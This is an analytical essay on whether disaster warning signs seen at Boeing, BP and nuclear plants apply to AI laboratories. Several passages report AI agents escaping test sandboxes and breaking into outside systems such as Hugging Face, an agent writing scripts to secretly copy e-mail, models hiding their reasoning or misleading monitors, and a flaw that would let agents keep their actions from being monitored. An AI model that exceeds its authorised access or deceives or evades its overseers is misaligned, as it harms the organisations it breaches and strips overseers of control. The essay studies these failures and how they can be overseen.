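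What employees write can be more informative than how often they complain. *Tone at the Bottom* (Campbell and Shang, 2022) used the text of anonymous employee reviews on Glassdoor to estimate each company's risk of misconduct. The text improved predictions beyond those based on the company's financial performance, industry, press coverage and past violations. This fits with Stubben and Welch's result, because an internal report reaches someone who can fix the problem, while a public review may come from an employee who has given up on getting it fixed or has already left.

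A model of this kind can be useful for finding misconduct but nearly useless for forecasting disasters, because disasters are much rarer. Suppose, using invented figures rather than Campbell and Shang's, that it flags 80% of the companies that will break the law and wrongly flags 20% of the others. If one company in ten will break the law, about 31% of the flagged companies will do so, and an inspector could reasonably start with them. If the model were just as accurate for disasters, and disasters struck 2 companies in 1,000, only 0.8% of the flagged companies would have one. Researchers also have to train the model on detected misconduct, so it may miss the companies that are best at hiding theirs.

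### From injuries to disasters

The average differences in these studies are mostly modest.

| Sign | Outcome counted | Average difference |
|---|---|---|
| Operating margin 7.6 percentage points lower | Airline accidents | about 8% more |
| Debt higher by 22% of assets | Workplace injuries the next year | 5.6% more |
| Profits that just meet or beat forecasts | Workplace injuries | about 12% more |
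| Short sellers targeting the company | Workplace injuries | 10% more |
| Sale of a reactor to an independent owner | Emergency shutdowns | no reliable change |
| More active use of an internal reporting system | Pending lawsuits | 6.9% fewer |

None of these outcomes is a disaster, and disasters are too rare for the same methods to work. Suppose again that 2 firms in 1,000 have a disaster each year and that half of all firms show a sign that raises the risk by 12%. A researcher would need more than a million firm-years of records (one firm-year is one firm observed for one year) to have a four-in-five chance of detecting that effect. Caskey and Ozel's 868 companies over ten years provide at most 8,680. Detecting a sign that doubled the risk would still take about 23,000 firm-years.

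Researchers therefore count more common events and assume that their frequency rises and falls with the risk of disaster. Hausman acknowledges this assumption, noting that nobody can directly measure the risk of a catastrophe at a nuclear plant. The assumption is plausible for emergency shutdowns, which involve the reactor itself, but much weaker for workplace injuries. According to Cohn and Wardlaw, the leading causes of injury in the United States are contact with objects, falls and overexertion, and the most common results are sprains, soreness and bruises.

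Cohn and Wardlaw mention the Texas City refinery explosion as an example of how tight budgets can endanger workers. But the refinery's injury rate was low in 2004, so it would have looked like a fairly safe workplace if it had been in their sample that year.

The true effect of cost cutting on disasters could be larger than its effect on injuries. A company that stops training forklift drivers will probably see more injuries within months. One that puts off replacing an open drum may see no change in its injury rate for years, because the drum doesn't cause routine injuries, so a study of injuries would miss the danger. Cohn and Wardlaw cite some evidence on more serious harm, including a study by Nie and Zhao (2015) that found more deaths at Chinese coal-mining companies with more debt. But deaths in coal mines are common enough for researchers to count, which is not true of most industries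 where people fear a disaster.

Even if the effects were as large for disasters as for injuries, they would be of little help in identifying the next firm to fail. If 10,000 firms had 20 disasters a year between them, and half of the firms had a 12% higher risk than the rest because they had narrowly met their profit forecasts, then on average 10.6 of the disasters would happen at that half and 9.4 at the rest. A regulator who inspected only the firms that narrowly met their forecasts would examine half the industry and miss nearly half the disasters.

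An average increase in risk can also come from a badly run minority of firms, as in the earlier invented example. If one pressured firm in ten had 2.2 times its normal risk and the other nine were unaffected, the average increase would still be 12%, but that figure would not show which firms were in danger. Caskey and Ozel's results for unions and insurance costs help narrow down which firms are at risk, and Rose's suggest that inspectors should look harder at smaller airlines when profits fall. Rose offered her findings as a guide to where regulators should focus extra effort, and Madsen warned travellers not to use his to choose an airline.

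## Whether AI laboratories show the signs seen at Boeing and BP

AI laboratories, the companies that build the most advanced AI models, are too few for the statistical methods that work on airlines and factories. At the hypothetical rate of 2 disasters a year per 1,000 firms, researchers would need about 23,000 firm-years of data to detect a sign that doubled the risk, which would take about 2,300 years with ten laboratories. Critics have instead compared the laboratories with individual organisations that had famous disasters. The laboratories have also had serious accidents of their own since the summer of 2026, which provide another source of evidence.

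### The comparison with Boeing, NASA and nuclear plants

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, set out the most developed version of the comparison. They studied the loss of *Challenger*, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island and the two 737 MAX crashes, and describe four mechanisms that they also see at AI laboratories:

- Production pressure shifts the burden of proof, so that people urging caution have to show that a launch is unsafe. AI laboratories compete with one another, and governments treat their progress as part of a contest between the United States and China.
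- False assurance from prior success means taking the absence of a disaster as evidence of safety. When a model passes its tests and causes no trouble after release, people trust both the model and the tests more.
- Structural secrecy keeps information from the people who need it, simply because large organisations divide work among teams and ranks. A safety researcher's concern may never reach the executives who decide on a release.
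- Erosion of independent oversight happens when a regulator comes to rely on the company it regulates. Boeing employees did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX for the FAA, and AI laboratories mostly write, apply and enforce their own safety policies.

In their view, a laboratory could complete every safety process it has and still drift towards disaster, without negligence or malice. This could happen through normalization of deviance, the gradual acceptance of departures from a safety standard.

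David Robinson made a different comparison, to nuclear plants, in *The Atlantic* in October 2026, after leaving OpenAI. He had overseen the safety reports for 12 model launches and led the drafting of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling models that could cause catastrophic harm. The Straits Times' *Ex-OpenAI engineer says AI needs layers of safety, like nuclear plants* reports that he wants laboratories to have several layers of safeguards, as nuclear plants do, so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* quotes his objection that "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing a system and improving its safeguards as problems appear, "guarantees periodic failures".

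Robinson finds that OpenAI lacks layers of safeguards. His examples of good practice were nuclear plants and busy airports, which rarely have disasters. Busy airports are under schedule pressure every day, so he cannot be arguing that pressure alone makes an organisation dangerous. An inspector could check for layers at a single laboratory by asking how many safeguards would have to fail before an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own) could do serious harm. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that Robinson cited a "kill switch" that had failed to stop a rogue agent.

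He knows OpenAI from the inside, but the steady flow of allegations to the nuclear regulator suggests that real plants are less orderly than his ideal. The plants' safeguards also took decades to build. Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* says the American nuclear industry set up a body to improve its operations only after Three Mile Island, and cautions that nuclear materials are easier to count than algorithms.

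Comparisons with BP are much harder to find, and the obvious one fits badly because the main warning sign at Texas City was cost cutting, while the leading laboratories are growing fast and have plenty of money. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it went public in November 2026. The laboratories are more like the metal mines where injuries rose with the price of metal.

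A rich company can still give one team too few resources. In 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of its computing power to its "superalignment" team, which worked on preventing advanced AI from disempowering or wiping out humanity. Tech Brew, citing *The New Yorker*, reports that the team received only 1% to 2%. That is a more specific sign than general commercial pressure, but it is hard to compare across companies because it can appear only at laboratories that made such a pledge.

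BP's reliance on its low injury rate may be a better parallel, because a model's test scores, like that rate, can be accurate but measure the wrong danger. Barkett and colleagues argue that laboratories treat good scores on standard tests as evidence of safety, even though models with such scores have behaved in worrying ways the tests were not designed to detect.

### Three cases that all ended in disaster

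Barkett and colleagues chose their three cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly. That is a good reason if the aim is to learn how organisations drift into danger, and they acknowledge that the cases do not show how often such drift ends in failure. But every case was a disaster, so their comparison, like the accident reports, includes no organisation with all four mechanisms and a good safety record.

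They partly fill the gap with a review by Sedlar and colleagues of 33 studies in high-risk industries. Because the review found similar dynamics in every industry, they suggest that any organisation managing risk under competitive pressure has them. If so, nearly all such organisations have these dynamics, including the many that never have a disaster, and finding them at OpenAI or Anthropic can hardly raise the estimated risk.

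One reply is that AI laboratories have an unusually bad combination of mechanisms. Barkett and colleagues write that mechanisms that appeared individually in the earlier cases appear together in AI. This is hard to reconcile with their statement, a few lines earlier, that all four mechanisms enabled the drift in all three cases. Competition could also produce several of the mechanisms at once, in which case counting them separately would exaggerate the evidence.

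They also call the present "the pre-disaster period of AI development", which assumes the disaster they are trying to show is likely. They note that engineers could inspect an O-ring and measure its erosion, while the relevant properties of an AI model are hard to measure, and they conclude that this difference from older technologies, if anything, heightens the concern. That may be right, but this argument rests on the nature of AI and would be just as strong if *Challenger* had landed safely.

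They acknowledge the central weakness in their argument, writing that "consistency is not proof". One would expect safety researchers to leave and safety policies to loosen if laboratories were drifting, but also if laboratories were learning and adapting under difficult conditions.

### Departures and reorganised teams

Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's superalignment team, left in 2024 and wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Robinson left in 2026, and an Anthropic researcher who gave dire warnings about the technology resigned the same year. Critics treat such exits as a sign of danger, but people often leave fast-growing technology companies. The venture capital firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that 80% of Anthropic's employees were still there two years after joining, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta.

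OpenAI's figure implies that about 18% of staff leave each year. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* cites an estimate by the research firm Glass.ai that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI have 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees. Three of the companies called the estimate too low, and xAI did not respond. If safety staff left at the OpenAI rate, the four companies would lose about 67 of them a year, more than one a week, even if nobody resigned in protest. At 10% a year they would lose about 37, which is still enough for a journalist to compile an alarming list of departures.

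Retention differs between laboratories, and the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI matches their reputations. But the SignalFire figures cover all employees, and nobody seems to have published separate figures for safety staff. Senior people in other jobs have also been leaving OpenAI. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) cites a count of 12 executives who left in about the first eight months of 2026, including the former chief operating officer. The head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, also left that summer, but his exit would be more striking if the rest of the leadership had stayed. The information a departing employee reveals is usually better evidence than the departure itself.

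Even a warning sign reported in the news can be uncertain. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. OpenAI denied it. In ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026), a spokesperson says that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to the new head of safety, Saachi Jain. The two sides agree that senior staff in existing teams now handle separate risks, but disagree about whether the Preparedness team still exists.

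TNW counts this as the third safety structure OpenAI has dismantled, after the superalignment and "AGI readiness" teams. It also gives the case for the change, which is that staff in a central team may write warnings that nobody acts on, while specialists who work alongside engineers can influence the design. OpenAI was reorganising much else at the time and had closed its video app, Sora. Without a count of how often technology companies merge or split teams, a reorganisation is weak evidence of anything.

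The year's best-known accident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the software company Hugging Face, was already over by the end of July. Whatever OpenAI did to the team at that point could not have been a warning of it.

### Shorter tests and open letters

Michael Wooldridge, a professor of AI at Oxford, warned in February 2026 that the technology was "not as rigorously tested as you would like it to be" and that the commercial pressure behind it was unbearable. The News International's *Could global AI race end in 'Hindenburg-style disaster'?* reports his fear of an accident prominent enough to destroy public confidence in AI, as the *Hindenburg* fire did for airships. The *Financial Times* gave a more concrete example in April 2025, reporting that OpenAI had cut safety testing of new models from months to days. OpenAI said automation had made its tests more efficient.

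Reduced testing was a plausible warning sign, but of a different failure from the one that occurred. Critics of short tests mostly feared what a model would do after release, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a cybersecurity test. More testing of the same kind would have given them more opportunities. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes unwanted behaviour by another model, built for long tasks, that the company's existing tests had not captured. Running those tests for longer might not have revealed it. How well the test environment contained the model, and whether the tests covered the right behaviour, mattered more than the number of days.

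Open letters are common at technology companies. In 2018 roughly 4,000 Google employees, about one in twenty, signed a letter against a military project. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board reinstated Sam Altman as chief executive. A letter can therefore have overwhelming staff support without being evidence about the product's safety.

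Jasmine Wang, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, counted 1,386 signatories to a petition asking the US government to pace AI development. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by the blogger Zvi, quotes her guess that this was 8% to 10% of staff at the leading laboratories. So many people rarely ask a government to slow their own industry, and these signatories know the technology well. But the petition was about all the laboratories, so it does not help an outsider choose which one to inspect first.

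The "MisAnthropic Statement" of November 2026 singled out Anthropic, accusing it of taking grave risks, and gathered more than 1,000 signatures, including those of Nobel laureates. It appeared the day before Anthropic's shares went on sale, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks, who belong to the Center for AI Safety, the group that organised it. The date was good for attracting attention, but it is not evidence of how dangerous the company was that week.

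### Three dismissals and a specific warning

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Wang and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the three believe OpenAI punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information. Korbak says the only reason OpenAI gave him was the way he had communicated with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI risks, although talking to METR was his job. Wang says she opened an executive's e-mail by mistake and reported it within minutes. OpenAI has not published evidence that would settle the matter.

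The dismissals may frighten other employees into silence, whichever side is right. OpenAI's employees would then complain less, and a critic who counts complaints might think the company is safer than it is.

The researchers' concern is more useful for prediction than the dispute over their dismissal. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* explains that today's agents reason in a written "chain of thought", which staff can read to see what an agent is trying to do. OpenAI had changed its models' design so that they could do more thinking before writing each word or so. The researchers feared this would make it easier for a model to hide its intentions.

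This sign resembles the Thiokol engineers' objection more closely than any other at AI laboratories. Specialists raised it, it concerns one feature and one way that feature could fail, and it is on record before any disaster of that kind. In late November Axios reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that some unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI had concealed their reasoning or misled the people monitoring them. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* summarises the claims, which come from unnamed employees. The claims support the researchers' fear but do not show that OpenAI's design change caused the behaviour, especially as Anthropic's models reportedly did the same.

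### Warnings before and after July 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to do well in the test. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’: Stuart Russell’s warning about AI agents rings true*. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during tests. Agents from Google and Meta also reportedly reached outside systems without permission.

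Warnings from before that week are worth separating from explanations that people offered afterwards.

| When | Who | What they warned of or blamed |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Jan Leike | Products taking priority over safety at OpenAI |
| 2025 | The website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Laboratories carrying on despite warning signs from their AI systems |
| February 2026 | Michael Wooldridge | Commercial pressure and too little testing |
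| Early July 2026 | Stuart Russell | Models deceiving and blackmailing people in tests |
| September 2026 | Barkett and colleagues | Four mechanisms, with the attack as evidence of one |
| October 2026 | David Robinson | Haste, and too few layers of safeguards |

Hindsight about the attack cannot have influenced the first four. *We Know What It Looks Like When a Problem Is Being Treated*, from If Anyone Builds It, had already contrasted laboratories with air traffic controllers, who investigate small oddities because several together can cause a catastrophe. Robinson's comparison with airports was therefore not invented to explain the attack. Four days before the attack began, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) quoted Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, calling the behaviour of models in tests "big, flashing red warning lights".

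None of the four warnings included a company, a month and a way of failing. Russell came closest, because he pointed to what models were already doing in tests, but his warning was about the technology. Leike and Wooldridge warned about pressure and priorities, which are also the subject of the Boeing comparison. A reader who took Leike and Wooldridge seriously in June would have had little reason to expect a break-in during a test rather than a harmful product.

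After July, critics could link the attack to haste. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November and blamed an internal culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports his claim that the attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. Bonta may prove right, but his claim needs a causal chain like the one the U.S. Chemical Safety Board found at Texas City, showing how a particular decision made to save time left out a particular safeguard, and how that led to the break-in. Robinson offers the start of such a chain when he attributes the recent mistakes to how fast people at OpenAI work. Careful organisations also make configuration errors, so an investigator would still have to show which check somebody skipped, and why.

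That July, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published safety grades for AI companies. The grades offer a small test of outsiders' judgment. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first in risk assessment because the company ran a broader range of tests and worked with a variety of outside testers. It gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. The worst known incident of the summer then came from OpenAI, during an assessment.

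OpenAI earned credit for its extensive testing of dangerous skills, and its agents escaped during that testing. The same fact can therefore look good or bad depending on the outcome. Still, one incident cannot refute a ranking, and OpenAI may also run far more agents than Mistral.

### Incidents that need no analogy

The strongest argument for worrying about AI laboratories comes from their own failures, not from a comparison with Boeing or BP. When an agent breaks into another company's systems, the laboratory has failed to contain it, and anyone can see that without judging the laboratory's culture. Like the eight serious incidents at the Texas City drum, these cases involve the same kind of equipment and failure that people fear on a larger scale. Counting them as failures also avoids the error in the near-miss experiments, where people gave managers credit for good luck. The limited harm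 so far does not show that the laboratories had their agents under control.

The incidents are hard to count. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe a single batch in September. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, while Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents. The figures differ so much because some are counts of break-ins or affected organisations, while the largest includes mere attempts to get around a safeguard.

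The number of incidents a laboratory reports also depends on how much it tests. Anthropic has said that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape a sandbox, a closed test environment, in 1.5% of test runs. At that rate, doubling the runs from 10,000 to 20,000 would raise the number of attempts from 150 to 300 with no change in the model. A laboratory will also report more incidents if it monitors better or searches its old records. In September, OpenAI introduced a new internal process for reporting safety issues, so its later counts may rise for the same reason that complaints at Boeing rose in 2024.

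Even the clearest incidents do little to distinguish one laboratory from another. Dario Amodei and others left OpenAI to found Anthropic as a more safety-focused company, yet Anthropic's models also got into outside systems. The signs that critics cite against OpenAI in particular, such as its reorganised teams, cannot explain what happened at Anthropic. Reports suggest that some of the incidents came about through a contractor that several laboratories shared. If so, those incidents are partly evidence about the contractor, and treating them as separate failures of several company cultures would repeat the mistake of counting one cause several times.

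Barkett and colleagues could fairly answer that their argument was always about the industry, so they would expect trouble at laboratories with different reputations. But someone who thinks the technology is hard to contain, even for careful companies, would expect the same thing. To tell the two explanations apart, investigators would have to find out whether laboratories under less pressure, or with more layers of safeguards, had fewer escapes per test run. No laboratory has published enough for outsiders to check this.

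Some disclosures suggest that the companies are cautious. In November OpenAI revealed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing e-mail to someone unauthorised, but had never run them. A company that hid its near misses would not have published this one. The incident also suggests that the problem persisted four months after the Hugging Face attack.

### Whether policies follow safety news or competitors

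Barkett and colleagues propose a way to distinguish drift from learning. Laboratories publish and revise safety policies, which set out the safeguards they must have before building or releasing a more capable model. Researchers could code every revision as stricter or looser and compare its timing with that of safety incidents and competitors' moves. If a laboratory is learning, its revisions should follow new safety information, and its thresholds for dangerous abilities should become more precise or stronger. If it is normalizing deviance, its revisions should follow competitors' moves, its rules should grow more permissive, and its exceptions for competition should become more firmly established.

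It is a good proposal because it could come out either way. Several changes at OpenAI and Anthropic show what the coding would involve.

| Change | Likely prompt | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its promise to hold back alone from developing a model it does not know how to make safe, early 2026 | Competition | Looser |
| OpenAI adds tests and monitoring for long-running models, by July 2026 | Failures during internal use | Stricter |
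| OpenAI agrees to give outside evaluators more access, September 2026 | The summer's incidents and a similar promise by Anthropic | Stricter |
| OpenAI bars internet access in training, by October 2026 | A model's escape attempt in September | Stricter |

The first change, which Fortune (2026) attributes to competitive pressure, fits normalization of deviance, and the second and fourth fit learning. The third followed both an accident and a competitor's move, and the competitor's move made OpenAI stricter. Competition can evidently make a company stricter or laxer, so researchers need to code the direction of a change separately from its timing.

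Four well-known changes are not enough to judge the full set. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, tracks changes to safety policies and violations of them. Its *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* draws on a larger collection and finds that when a commitment conflicts with a launch, companies tend to put the launch first. To work out how often this happens, the group would also have to count the times a company kept a commitment to its own disadvantage, which rarely make the news.

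The timing of a revision is weaker evidence of competitive pressure than it seems, because competitors launch models so often. Suppose a laboratory's rivals launch 12 major models a year at random times. About 63% of all dates would fall within a month after a launch, so most revisions would follow a launch that closely even if the laboratory ignored its competitors. With a one-week window, the figure would be about 21%. There were so many safety incidents in 2026 that a defender of the laboratories could match revisions to incidents just as easily. A fair study would fix the window in advance and have people code the text without knowing which company wrote it or when.

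### Training pauses and a shelved release

OpenAI has stopped work several times for safety reasons. It suspended internal access to its long-running model when the unexpected failures appeared, and restored limited access after adding safeguards. In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. The same month, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

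These decisions count against the comparison with *Challenger*. Thiokol's managers took only hours to withdraw their advice against launching, and BP kept using its open drum after eight serious incidents. OpenAI gave up a release and some training time while it was competing hard with Anthropic and preparing to go public. A company that always made those urging caution prove their case would have been more likely to go ahead.

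Pauses are not very strong evidence, though, because organisations that go on to have disasters pause too. NASA had postponed *Challenger*'s launch several times before the morning of the accident. A pause is informative if it lasts until somebody has found the fault and tested the repair. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that in September OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems, and they found ways to escape and reach the internet. OpenAI says it fixed the weaknesses before it resumed training on 1 October. That is much closer to testing the margin of safety than to assuming it from past success, though outsiders have only OpenAI's account of the repairs.

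Zvi notes in *AI #195* that OpenAI had released GPT-6.1's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by 19 November. In seven weeks, OpenAI may have corrected the behaviour that stopped the earlier model, or it may have become more willing to accept that behaviour. The best evidence would be both models' results on the same tests, judged against a limit that OpenAI had set before seeing the newer model's results.

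TNW's original article on the Preparedness team, in August, had suggested another test, which was whether OpenAI would announce its next pause or somebody else would discover it. OpenAI announced the September pause itself. Anthropic told Axios in November that it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us". That statement will be easier to judge once there is a case in which Anthropic held back at a loss to itself.

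### Weaker outside oversight

Most of the evidence that pressure is common and usually harmless comes from industries with outside safeguards, such as the fuel rules that bind Ryanair and the regulator that can shut down a reactor. AI laboratories have far fewer outside safeguards, so their critics can reasonably object to using those low base rates of harm to judge the laboratories.

An independent inspector could make a large difference. If one would catch half of the dangerous mistakes that a company misses, then a company without an inspector has twice the risk of an inspected company with the same habits. This is a reason for caution at every laboratory, including those whose staff are happy and whose teams never change. The lack of an inspector also makes "erosion" a slightly misleading word for what Barkett and colleagues describe. The FAA had the legal power to refuse to certify the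 737 MAX and delegated much of the work to Boeing, but no American regulator has comparable power over the release of an AI model.

Some oversight is developing. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators, including METR. The evaluators will have access to unreleased models, training data and source code, and OpenAI has promised public reports. The company has linked the arrangement to a voluntary accord it signed with five other technology companies at the White House in September. Balesni had feared that OpenAI would use the October dismissals as an excuse to cut METR off, but so far it has not.

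In an earlier pilot review with such access, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the two groups it had repaired all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. OpenAI needed nobody's approval to resume training, whereas an aircraft maker would normally need the regulator's approval before a repaired design could carry passengers.
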